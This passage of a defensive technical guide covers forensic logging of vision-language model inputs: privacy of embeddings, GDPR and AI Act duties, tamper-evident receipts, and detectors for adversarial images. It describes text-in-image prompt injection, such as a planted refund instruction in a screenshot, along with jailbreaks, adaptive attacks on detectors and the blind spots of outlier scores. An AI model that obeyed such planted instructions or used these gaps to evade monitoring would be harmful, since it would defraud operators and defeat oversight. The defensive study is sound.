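Adding random noise is a weak protection. Athanasiou and colleagues found that noise light enough to leave CLIP's scene recognition almost intact did not make the redrawn pictures any less faithful. Noise heavy enough to do so reduced recognition from 84% to 17%. Their method trains a small network to remove the details a generator needs while keeping those a classifier needs. In its best settings, it made the pictures much less faithful and reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point. With a vision-language model, it gave a smaller privacy gain and made the model worse at counting and reading text.

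That study did not cover the detection of adversarial images. Such a network removes fine detail that may reveal a faint perturbation, so an operator would have to measure detection again before using the network on a log.

George and colleagues tried a simpler method. They estimated the directions in which embeddings of different people vary and projected every embedding onto the remaining directions. For CLIP, with the most training photographs per person, recognition on the celebrity set fell only from 20% to 13%, while chance is about 0.01%. On a second set of faces it fell from 14% to 2%. They describe the result as close to chance, which overstates the method's effect on CLIP.

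Another option is to multiply every vector by a secret rotation matrix Q, which, like the rotation in the encoder-update example, leaves similarity searches unaffected. A thief without Q can't feed the vectors straight into a public image generator. But a thief who also has pairs of images and stored vectors, perhaps from their own uploads, can fit a translation matrix as Chen and colleagues did. If W translates the original embeddings, then WQ⁻¹ translates the rotated ones equally well, and the thief can fit it without knowing Q. A secret rotation is a useful extra obstacle, but the log still needs the access controls that the operator would apply to the images. Liu and colleagues give the same advice about document vectors.

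### When an embedding is personal or biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. An embedding stored next to an account ID is personal data even if the picture shows only a lamp, because it shows what a particular customer uploaded. Replacing the ID with a code doesn't change this if the operator can reverse the code. The EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data need not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside company that hosts only the vectors might rely on this ruling, but the reconstruction results make that argument harder when the vectors come from documents or patches.

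Biometric data is a narrower category, which Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing it to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Under recital 51, photographs do not automatically fall under this rule.

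The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the definition to cameras in its Guidelines 3/2019. One example is a shop that estimates customers' age and gender to choose advertisements. Article 9 does not apply to this as biometric processing if the system creates no templates for identifying individuals, but it applies from the start if the shop wants to recognise returning customers.

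The guidelines don't discuss CLIP embeddings, but the same reasoning applies fairly clearly to most logs. An embedding from a face-recognition encoder, stored to match people, is biometric data under Article 9. A general-purpose embedding stored to find manipulated images probably isn't covered by that rule, even if a face is visible, because the operator isn't trying to identify anyone. That changes if an investigator uses the log to find every picture of a particular person. The operator should prohibit such searches unless a lawyer has approved them, and shouldn't run a face-recognition encoder on the images just because it might produce better scores. Article 9 also covers health data, so the embedding of a hospital's X-ray needs protection too.

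### Keeping enough to investigate

According to Microsoft, AI systems often come with minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs, and "those same defaults narrow the forensic record" when investigators need to establish how an attacker manipulated the system. Its guidance, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, says that customers will have to compromise somewhat on both privacy and the ability to investigate. It recommends deciding on the balance before an incident and documenting the retention periods.

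Different periods for different data make a workable compromise. For the shop's assistant, they might look like this:

| Data | Example period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resized images from all traffic | 3 days | Time for fraud checks and complaints |
| Prompts, responses and tool calls | 30 days | Investigating reports that arrive late |
| Pooled embeddings from all traffic | 90 days | Finding images related to a known attack |
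| Full records of sessions with refunds | 6 months | Payment disputes |
| Full records of a random 1% | 12 months | Reference sets and estimates of missed attacks |
| Full records of flagged images | Until the case closes, with a review every 6 months | Evidence |

The periods are illustrative, and the operator has to justify its own under the GDPR, which lets it keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. Short periods also limit investigations. If a search on day 60 finds an embedding close to that of a known attack, the investigator can say that the two images were probably similar but can't look at the older one because it has been deleted.

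Images, embeddings and account details should be kept in separate stores, encrypted with separate keys. An analyst who tracks overall traffic then needs access only to the embeddings, and someone who steals them doesn't also get customers' names. An investigator who needs all three should have to give a case number. The system should record who searched, what they searched for and how many results they downloaded. Searching for the neighbours of one suspicious image might return a few hundred records, so a download of three million vectors should trigger an alarm.

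Embeddings are hard to delete completely because copies accumulate. Many vector databases first hide a deleted vector from search results and erase it only when they next rebuild the index. Copies may also remain in backups, an analyst's export or the reference set. For images, the operator can encrypt each day's files with a new key and destroy the key after three days, which makes both the files and their backups unreadable. This doesn't work for a search index that holds unencrypted vectors in memory, so the operator also has to schedule index rebuilds. To test deletion, the operator can upload a few marked images, let them expire, and then search every copy of the index for their embeddings.

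### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The shop's assistant would probably not be one. Three articles of the Act divide the duties between the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work.

| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
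| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Articles 19 and 26 both require a retention period that suits the system's purpose. It can be shorter than six months only if other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides for it. If the system's prompts and responses form part of these logs, the 30 days in the shop's schedule would be too short. OWASP's guide mentions Article 12 as an example of rules under which companies are expected to keep records for several years. Article 12 sets no retention period, but industry rules will require some companies to keep logs for longer.

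None of the three articles mentions embeddings. Article 12 requires logging events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and let deployers monitor its operation. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, a provider could probably comply without storing embeddings. Article 15 provides a better legal reason to store them because it requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to detect and respond to adversarial examples, though it doesn't specify how.

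The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Making changes to the log detectable

After a disputed refund, the customer, the shop and the model's provider may each have a reason to want the log to record something different. OWASP recommends signed receipts, which can't prevent changes to the log but make them detectable. The procedure for the order-page screenshot with the planted instruction would be as follows.

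1. The server computes a hash of the input, which includes the resized screenshot and all the text the model received.
2. It computes a second hash of the processing context, such as the model versions, the sampling settings and the tools available.
3. It computes a third hash of the output, which includes the raw response and the refund call.
4. It joins the three hashes into one record, r = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", and signs r with a private key.
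5. It sends a hash of the signature to an independent time-stamp authority under the RFC 3161 standard. The authority returns its own signed statement of when it received the hash, without ever receiving the screenshot.

An investigator can check the record later by recomputing the hashes from the stored data and verifying both signatures. If someone has replaced the screenshot, h₁ no longer matches. The outside timestamp is necessary because anyone who holds the shop's signing key could otherwise backdate a new receipt.

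A signature on the response alone would prove only that the shop's server signed the words "refund approved" at some point. Someone could attach the signed words to a different screenshot, and the signature would still be valid. With conventional software, replaying the recorded input would expose the swap, but a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had changed the record. The receipt therefore has to tie the response to the image and settings that produced it.

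The receipt should also include the stored embedding, among the data the second hash covers. An investigator should check the hash of the stored embedding rather than a recomputed one, since even a rounding difference would change the hash.

Separate receipts don't reveal that someone has deleted a whole record. Including the previous record's hash in each new one mostly solves this, since removing a record breaks the link to the next. A single timestamp can then cover a batch of records. At a million images a day, the server would create about 12 records a second, but timestamping the latest record once a minute would also cover every earlier record in the chain. An attacker who controls the server can still sign false records as they are written. For agents, OWASP recommends storage that the agent cannot modify.

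The log keeps its chain of hashes permanently and deletes images after three days. A hash doesn't reveal the deleted image, but anyone who has a copy of the original input could use the hash to confirm that the customer once sent it. To prevent this, the server can add a long random number to each input before hashing it, and delete that number together with the image. The remaining hash then can't confirm anything about the image, and the chain stays intact.

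## Scoring one image against a set of clean images

An outlier score measures how far the embedding in one log record lies from the embeddings in a reference set. The score depends on the set as much as on the image, so an operator has to choose the reference images as carefully as the formula.

### How many reference images to collect

The shop in the earlier examples keeps a random 1% of its traffic for twelve months, which is a good source of reference images because no detector influenced the selection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how many images the shop needs. They scored pictures by their distance to the nearest neighbours in ImageNet, a collection with about 1,000 photographs in each of 1,000 categories. A random 1% of ImageNet worked about as well as all of it when they reduced the number of neighbours,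 k, from 1,000 to 10.

In both cases, k was roughly equal to the number of reference images per category. This suggests collecting at least k images of every kind that should count as normal. If lamps make up 0.1% of the shop's traffic and k is 10, a set of 10,000 images will contain ten lamps on average and often fewer, so 20,000 images would be safer. Sun and colleagues tested unfamiliar photographs on image classifiers, not attacks on a vision-language model, so the operator should also check whether doubling the set still changes the ranking of some test images.

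### Separate sets for products and cameras

A service that handles both product photographs and screenshots should keep a separate reference set for each. The two kinds of image differ so much that an altered photograph could easily fall within the wide spread of a combined set.

An image's embedding can also depend on how the picture was taken and processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 vision encoders and found traces of both in their embeddings, most strongly in encoders trained to match images with text. From these encoders' embeddings, simple classifiers could identify the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. With one version of CLIP, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device (smartphone or other camera).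 Content may partly explain this, since people photograph different things with their phones. But many encoders could still identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance when the researchers masked 95% of each picture.

Harmless pictures from the shop's website could therefore score high against a reference set drawn entirely from its phone app. The operator can assign images to separate sets by upload route or file format, both of which its own servers record. Camera details inside the file are less reliable because the sender can edit them. Each split leaves fewer images per set, so splitting is worthwhile only if clean images from one source score noticeably higher than the rest against the combined set.

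### Keeping attack images out

GeoDetect, the method by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, assumes that the clean images include no attacks, but images taken from logged traffic may include some. If ten near-copies of an attack image enter the reference set and the score uses ten neighbours, the next copy will have ten very close neighbours and look ordinary.

The operator can reduce this risk by waiting until fraud checks and complaints are complete before admitting an image, and by excluding sessions under investigation. Limiting the number of images per account would also restrict how much of the reference set one attacker could fill. Ramos and colleagues accepted at most ten pictures per photographer per month so that a few prolific people wouldn't dominate their collection. The operator should also count near-copies as a single image.

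Staff should look at the most isolated images but not delete them all, because removing harmless but unusual images narrows the set and raises the number of false alarms. Staff also need to look at a random sample, because an order page with a planted instruction may have an ordinary embedding. A few thousand images that someone has checked individually make a useful second set. If an image looks unusual against the checked set but normal against the large one, the large set may contain related attacks.

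### When to rebuild the set

An encoder update requires a new reference set, since old and new embeddings aren't comparable. When a new kind of legitimate use is expected, examples of it can be added to the existing set. For instance, before the shop starts selling garden furniture, it can add embeddings of the suppliers' photographs, then replace them with embeddings of customers' pictures once staff have reviewed enough of those. Adding all recent traffic automatically would gradually make repeated attack images count as normal, although it would be easier.

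The log should record which version of the reference set was used to compute each score. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a score changed because of the image or because of the set.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The clean embeddings have a mean of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. The two numbers are uncorrelated. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, 2 and 0.5, so the clean points form a wide, flat cloud.

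One new image has the embedding (3, 0) and another has (0, 1.5). In ordinary distance from the mean, the first is 3 away and the second only 1.5. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction before adding them up:

- for (3, 0): √(3²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 1.5
- for (0, 1.5): √(0²/4 + 1.5²/0.25) = 3

The second image is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but twice as unusual, because it is three standard deviations away in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

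### Four outlier scores

In the table below, z is the embedding of the new image, u₁ … uₙ are the reference embeddings, and r₁ … r_k are the distances from z to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The amount of work is calculated for 50,000 reference images and 768 numbers per embedding.

| Score | Formula | Unusual if | Multiplications per image | Vectors to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
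| Mean distance to k nearest neighbours | (r₁ + … + r_k) / k | High | 38 million | Pooled embedding |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) | High | 0.6 million | Pooled embedding |
| Kernel density estimate | (1/n) Σᵢ K(z − uᵢ) | Low | 38 million | Pooled embedding |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | −k / Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_k) | High | 38 million per layer | One vector from each of several layers |

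All four take little compute compared with running a vision encoder. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports about 6 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU for nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis scoring, including the encoder. A simple confidence score took almost as long.

**Mean distance to the k nearest neighbours** is low if the reference set contains at least k similar images. It needs no assumption about the overall shape of the data. If the operator drew 1,000 clean points from the two-dimensional cloud, the tenth-nearest would typically be about 0.25 from (3, 0) and 0.7 from (0, 1.5), so this score would also rank the second image as more unusual. No reference set is that dense in 768 dimensions, so differences along the high-variance directions dominate the distances, and a small shift in a direction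 along which clean images vary little can barely change the score.

Sun and colleagues found it critical to scale every embedding to length one before measuring distances, because their classifier gave familiar images longer vectors, which made those images look far apart. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' formula omits this step, and models such as CLIP are trained differently, so an operator should test with and without scaling. With unit-length vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so an existing cosine-similarity search gives the same neighbours.

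**Mahalanobis distance** needs only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each number and the way each pair varies together. The operator can compute both once and keep scoring after deleting the reference images. But a single mean is a poor summary of a service that handles very different kinds of images. If shoes cluster around (−5, 0) and lamps around (5, 0), an image at (0, 0) gets the lowest possible score even though nothing in the set resembles it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used a separate mean for each category and combined several layers of an image classifier. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without categories worked as well on classifiers. This is encouraging for an operator with no labels, but the problem with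 widely separated clusters remains.

Directions with almost no variance can also make the score unstable. If the variance is 10⁻⁸, a shift of 0.001 counts as ten standard deviations. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes dropping directions with a variance below about 10⁻⁷. *Igeood* (2022) mentions a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions with no variance at all. Both help, but an attack that shows up only in the dropped directions will no longer affect the score.

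*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) studied this score on six encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Dividing by the variance reduced the leading directions' share of the embedding's length from about two-thirds to between 9% and 27%, so the score mostly measures directions in which clean images vary little. Its ranking of images agreed well with a separate estimate of density, but the distances of clean images varied about six to eight times as much as a normal distribution predicts.

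The threshold has to come from the measured scores of clean images, because one taken from a statistical table can flag far too many of them. If embeddings of 768 numbers were normally distributed, clean distances would average 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and only about one in 600 would exceed 29.8. On 5,000 everyday photographs, Ahnouch and Elaachak measured an average of 27.4 and a standard deviation of 3.9. If those distances were roughly bell-shaped, over a quarter of the clean images would exceed 29.8.

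Those clean images must also come from outside the reference set, because the covariance matrix fits the images it was estimated from too closely. Even for normally distributed 768-dimensional embeddings, with a reference set of 5,000 images, the average squared distance of new clean images would be 18% higher than that of the reference images. With 1,000 images it would be more than four times as high, and with 50,000 it would be about 2% higher.

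Attack images in the set make new attacks look more normal. If 2% of the points in the two-dimensional example were attack images at (0, 3), the variance of the second coordinate would rise from 0.25 to 0.42, and the Mahalanobis distance of (0, 1.5) would fall from 3 to about 2.2.

**A kernel density estimate** places a small hill over each reference embedding and adds up their heights at z. With a Gaussian kernel, a hill's height at distance r from its centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets the hill's width. The estimate uses the whole reference set without assuming that it has a single centre.

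Its main weakness is its sensitivity to the bandwidth, h. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used h = 0.1, at which a reference image at distance 0.5 contributes about 245 times as much as one at 0.6, so the score depends almost entirely on the closest few images. Beyond a distance of about 1.4, a hill's height is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. Unless the software works with logarithms, it will give a density of zero to every image that is farther than this from all the reference images. If h is very large, exp(−r²/2h²) is close to 1 − r²/2h², and the score ranks images only by their ordinary distance from the mean, so the benefit of having separate hills is lost.

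**Local intrinsic dimensionality** measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly in m dimensions, the number within radius r grows as r^m, and the formula estimates m. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of about 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because none is much closer than the others. An image pushed away from the clean data may also have many reference images at similar distances and none close by. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't measure how far the image is from the reference images.

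*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced the score for detecting attacks on image classifiers. GeoDetect computes it at several layers and combines the results with a logistic regression, so it needs example attacks for training and vectors that most logs won't contain. An operator can compute a one-layer version from pooled embeddings, but test results for the full version don't apply to it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the score ineffective on two small-image datasets when the attacker had made the image using a different model. This is a serious limitation when attackers don't have a copy of the service's model.

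### GeoDetect's argument for distance

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues explain in four steps why these scores should work on vision-language models.

1. Clean embeddings vary mostly along a few directions.
2. An attacker who wants adversarial embeddings to differ as much as possible from clean ones should choose the displacement d that makes dᵀΣ⁻¹d largest. For a given length, that is a displacement in a direction with little clean variance. In the two-dimensional example, a vertical shift of 1 contributes 4 to this quantity and a horizontal shift of 1 contributes only 0.25.
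3. Adversarial embeddings therefore leave the surface near which clean embeddings lie. Clean ones stay within a distance α of it, while adversarial ones are at least γ away.
4. If γ is more than 3α, an adversarial embedding has a greater expected distance to a random clean embedding than a clean one does.

The first step has good support. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate that one CLIP model effectively uses about 95 of its 768 dimensions. The second step is more doubtful, because an attacker wants a particular output from the model and has no reason to want an unusual embedding. The derivation also assumes normal distributions, which *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) calls a crude approximation for CLIP.

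The second step gives the attacker's best embedding as z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where λ is a positive constant. This multiplies the part of z along each direction by λ/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the variance in that direction. The factor is always less than 1, so no part of the embedding grows. It is smallest where the variance is largest, so the sparse directions make up a larger share of the result. If the clean mean is at zero, the adversarial embedding ends up closer to it. CLIP's embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so their mean is not at zero, and shrinking an embedding could move it away from the others. The increase in distance therefore depends on both where the clean embeddings lie and how unevenly they vary.

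An image that leaves the surface doesn't necessarily end up farther from the clean images either. Suppose the horizontal axis is the surface in the two-dimensional example, and an attack moves an image from (3, 0) to (0, 1.5). The mean squared distance to a random clean point falls from 13.25 to 6.5, because the image has moved towards the middle of the cloud. The result is much the same if all the clean points lie within 0.4 of the axis, which would satisfy the condition that γ exceeds 3α. The Mahalanobis distance still doubles, so it is a better choice than ordinary distance for this kind of displacement.

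Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also checked the argument on a CLIP model with 10,000 or so test photographs from a newer version of ImageNet.

The adversarial embeddings did have more of their length in the directions that clean images use least, but their largest differences from clean embeddings were among the twenty directions that clean images use most. The attacks moved embeddings in both kinds of direction, so the argument explains only part of the effect.

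### From the argument to a procedure

To score an image with CLIP, GeoDetect draws a random batch of 128 clean embeddings. It computes the image's mean distance to the ten nearest and estimates local intrinsic dimensionality from the 100 nearest. Those 100 are most of the batch, so the estimate is hardly local. For Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, it uses statistics from the whole clean dataset. The researchers made an attacked copy of each test image, used 80% of the combined clean and attacked images to set thresholds and train the logistic regression, and tested on the rest.

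An operator should use a fixed reference set rather than copy the random batches, because it avoids two problems. With random batches, the same image would get a different score each time, which makes the scores awkward to use as evidence. A batch of 128 may also contain too few relevant images. If lamps were 2% of the shop's traffic, a batch would include two or three on average, so most of a lamp's ten nearest neighbours would be something else.

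### Where the argument may not apply

The clearest gap is text-in-image attacks, which plant written instructions in an image. GeoDetect relies on the argument that perturbing a clean image displaces its embedding. A planted instruction is ordinary visible content, so there is no reason under that argument to expect a high score. The paper's main experiments cover faint pixel changes, with or without changes to the accompanying text, but not images with planted instructions.

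Those experiments also used attacks designed to shift either the embedding that most of the scores examine or a joint image-and-text embedding. An attack on a model that writes text, such as NVIDIA's on the traffic light, targets the next word instead, so it may shift the pooled embedding much less.

Harmless changes can also produce an unusual embedding. Compression and camera type affect the embedding, so a phone app update that compresses pictures more heavily could raise the scores of all its users' images.

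### Comparing an image with category names

An encoder such as CLIP puts images and text in the same space, so an operator can also compare an image with words. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score called maximum concept matching. The operator lists the categories that the service expects and embeds a phrase such as "this is a photo of a lamp" for each. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and phrase i, the score is

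maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ is a temperature, set to 1 in most of their tests. A low score means that no category fits much better than the others.

Suppose the shop lists shoes, lamps and jackets. A photograph of a shoe has similarities of 0.28, 0.18 and 0.17, which give a score of 0.357. A chest X-ray has similarities of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.16, and scores 0.336, barely above the minimum of one-third. Adding the same amount to all three similarities wouldn't change the score, so an image equally similar to all three categories gets the minimum score, however high those similarities are. The minimum depends on the number of categories, so the operator has to set a new threshold whenever that number changes.

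The method needs no reference images, which is useful just after an encoder update. It works with a stored pooled embedding if that embedding is in the space shared with text. Patch vectors from an earlier layer usually aren't in that space, and after a vision encoder is fine-tuned, its embeddings may no longer align with those of the original text encoder.

Maximum concept matching is much less suitable for finding attacks. Ming and colleagues designed it to find images outside the listed categories, but an attacker may want the model to mistake a shoe for a lamp. If the attack succeeds, the image matches "lamp" strongly and gets a normal score. In Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison, the method usually did worse than the distance scores.

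Crowded images are also difficult to score. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GL-MCM* that existing methods of this type assume a single, centred object. *GL-MCM* adds scores for local parts of the image, which can't be computed from a log that holds only a pooled embedding.

### Comparing an image with a fixed bank of prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the whole list of similarities instead of reducing it to the best match. They use 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The prompts don't depend on the service's own categories. Each image gets a vector s of 70 similarities, which the service can log in 140 bytes or recompute from the pooled embedding.

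For each group of prompts, the method estimates the mean and covariance of the similarities from clean images, blending the covariance with a simpler estimate to keep it stable. It then computes the new image's squared Mahalanobis distance. An altered photograph of a shoe might match "object" prompts as strongly as a clean one but have an unusual pattern of similarities within the group. This distance could reveal the alteration even when the best match would not.

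The full method combines 43 measurements into one score, using a small neural network trained on clean and adversarial images. The measurements include how similarity is distributed across the groups and whether related prompts give similar results. Two of them require the original image, because they compare it with slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies. These two also raise the time per image from about 13 to 29 milliseconds, because the encoder must process four versions. An operator who has deleted the image can still compute the other 41, but would have to train the network on those alone.

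A bank of prompts can miss some changes in the embedding. The 70 similarities are projections onto 70 directions in a space of several hundred dimensions, so a displacement orthogonal to all of them leaves their proportions unchanged. Distance scores on the full embedding can still detect that displacement, so it is worth computing them alongside the prompt similarities.

The investigator also gets a list of the words whose similarity to the image is unusual, which a single distance can't provide. An operator worried about text-in-image attacks could add prompts that resemble likely instructions, such as a request to approve a refund. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a bank with no group for written text, so their results don't show how well this would work. Ordinary order pages also mention refunds, so the operator would need a reference set of them to interpret the similarities.

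## Checking whether the response fits the image

Outlier scores use only the image's embedding, so they miss attacks that leave the embedding looking ordinary. The stored response adds evidence of how the model interpreted the image. If a customer photographs a shoe and the model describes a table lamp, the log contains a contradiction even if the embedding looks ordinary. Several published methods look for such contradictions, and they differ considerably in what logged data they require.

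### Comparing the response with the image embedding

The simplest check is the cosine similarity between the stored image embedding and a text embedding of the response, computed with an encoder such as CLIP. The similarity depends on the kind of response, because a caption names things in the picture and an answer like "yes" does not. The operator should therefore compare each similarity with those of clean exchanges for the same task. Suppose one-word answers average 0.20, and captions average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A similarity of 0.20 is then normal for a one-word answer but 2.7 standard deviations below the average for a caption.

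Even with the right baseline, very short answers are hard to check. "Stop" and "go" probably fit a photograph of a traffic light about equally well. Software could first combine the question and the answer into a statement about the picture, such as "the traffic light is green". CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so the operator has to split longer responses into sentences and score each one. Some responses, such as "refund approved", don't describe the image, so a low similarity for them isn't evidence of an attack.

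The published evidence for this check is weak. In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) tried it on seven vision-language models, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. It classified between 51% and 62% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that models like CLIP largely ignore word order and often miss who is doing what, or where. But in most of these tests the attacker's target was a randomly chosen caption, so the response should have named the wrong objects, and word order would hardly have mattered. The poor result is therefore partly unexplained, and it was reported by the developers of a competing method. Since the check needs very little computation, it is worth testing on an operator's own traffic before dismissing it.

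### When the attack and the response agree

If an attacker alters the photograph of the shoe so that its embedding lands among those of lamps, and the model then describes a lamp, an operator who compares the response with that embedding will find that they agree. In the ImageBind experiment, the alteration raised the image's similarity to the attacker's text far above that of clean images. An alarm for low similarity would have missed it, but one for unusually high similarity might have caught it, so the operator should set both.

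A separate encoder offers a better chance of finding the mismatch, because it may still place the picture among shoes, far from the word "lamp". With both encoders available, the combination of results is informative:

| Response fits the deployed model's embedding | Response fits the separate encoder's embedding | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An ordinary exchange, a text-in-image attack, or a perturbation that misleads both encoders |
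| Yes | No | A perturbation aimed at the deployed model's encoder, or a subject the separate encoder handles badly |
| No | Yes | A detail that the deployed model's pooled embedding has averaged away |
| No | No | A model error, a response about something else, or an attack on the model's choice of words |

Many operators can fill in only the second column, because the deployed model's vectors often have no matching text encoder.

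The separate encoder fails when it shares the weakness that the attacker exploited. Many open vision-language models use a version of CLIP as their vision encoder, so an operator who picks CLIP for monitoring may be using the same encoder the attacker targeted. Encoders with similar training data can also make similar mistakes. A text-in-image attack may pass the check even when the encoder makes no mistake. If the planted line in the order-page screenshot mentions a refund and the response does too, any encoder that can recognize text will score them as a match.

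### Redrawing the image from the response

MirrorCheck compares two images instead of comparing an image with text. It gives the model's caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, embeds the generated image, and measures the cosine similarity between that embedding and the original image's embedding. If the model described a shoe as a lamp, the generator draws a lamp, and the similarity should be low.

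MirrorCheck generates an image from the model's caption and compares it with the input image, which worked far better than comparing the input image with the caption directly. For BLIP-2, an open captioning model, Fares and colleagues averaged the similarities from five versions of CLIP and caught 89% of images altered to produce a chosen caption, with a false-positive rate of 11%. The scores for clean and attacked images overlap because captions omit details and the image generator adds its own. With one of the five encoders, similarities ranged from 0.15 to 0.94 for clean images and from 0.05 to 0.83 for attacked ones. On another model, MiniGPT-4, MirrorCheck classified only about two-thirds of the images correctly.

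The choice of encoder can reverse the result. The table gives results for two of the encoders on the same attack against UniDiffuser, which can both caption and generate images.

| Encoder used for the comparison | Mean similarity, clean | Mean similarity, attacked | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 92% | 8.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 37% | 64% |

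With ViT-B/32, attacked images looked more consistent with their captions than clean ones did, probably because the attack targeted this encoder. Fares and colleagues mention this risk in general but don't apply it to this result. But the targeting can't be the whole explanation, because the same encoder classified about 90% of images correctly when a different generator, ControlNet, made the pictures.

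Fares and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker takes the detector into account. With one encoder, the detector's accuracy was 90% if the attacker didn't know which encoder it was and 55% if they did. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, it was 75%. These figures are all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that the test used very few images. In another small test, the detector drew encoders at random from a pool of ten and added a little noise to their weights. With seven or more encoders, accuracy exceeded 98% even though the attacker knew the whole pool. All ten were versions of CLIP or its open-source counterpart, OpenCLIP, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection an unrelated encoder would add.

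The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a faster, slightly less accurate generator setting. It also needs a response that describes the picture. For an answer like "go", the operator would have to ask the model for a caption, and the attack may not affect the caption in the same way.

MirrorCheck and the next three methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers tested them mostly on open models from that period. The mechanisms still apply to newer models, but their error rates may differ.

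### Altering the image and asking again

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) observes that a slight blur, rotation or mask often stops an adversarial image from working but changes the model's answer to an ordinary photograph very little. Its detector makes altered copies of the input, typically four to eight, sends each one to the model, and measures how much the responses differ.

1. It converts each response into a vector and computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between every pair of responses.
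2. It divides each row of similarities by its sum, which gives response i a profile Qᵢ that adds up to 1.
3. It compares every pair of profiles using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log(Qᵢ(k)/Qⱼ(k)), which is zero when the two profiles are identical.
4. It flags the input if any Dᵢⱼ reaches a threshold, or if every response is a refusal.

Suppose three copies of the traffic-light image produce "stop", "stop" and "go", and the two words have a similarity of 0.5. The profile for "stop" is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the profile for "go" is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The larger of the two divergences is 0.22, well above the threshold of 0.025 that JailGuard uses for images on MiniGPT-4. If the third response had instead been a rewording of the first, with a similarity of 0.9, the divergence would have been about 0.005 and the image would have passed.

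JailGuard classified 83% of image inputs correctly, but that figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. On text inputs, it let through more than 80% of benign prompts, so its false-positive rate there could have been almost 20%.

Performance also depends heavily on the model. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested JailGuard on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It detected 94% of them on GPT-4V but only 32% on InstructBLIP. They attribute the difference to how readily each model refuses harmful requests. JailGuard's settings may also explain some of the difference, since its developers recommend tuning them for each model. The check took eight to nine times as long as answering the question normally.

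An investigator can add this check to a replay. Random sampling alone can change a response, so the investigator should also send the original image several times and see whether responses to the altered copies vary more. Consistent responses are weak evidence that the image is clean, because a planted instruction in large, clear type would probably survive a slight blur, and the model could follow it every time.

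### Denoising the image

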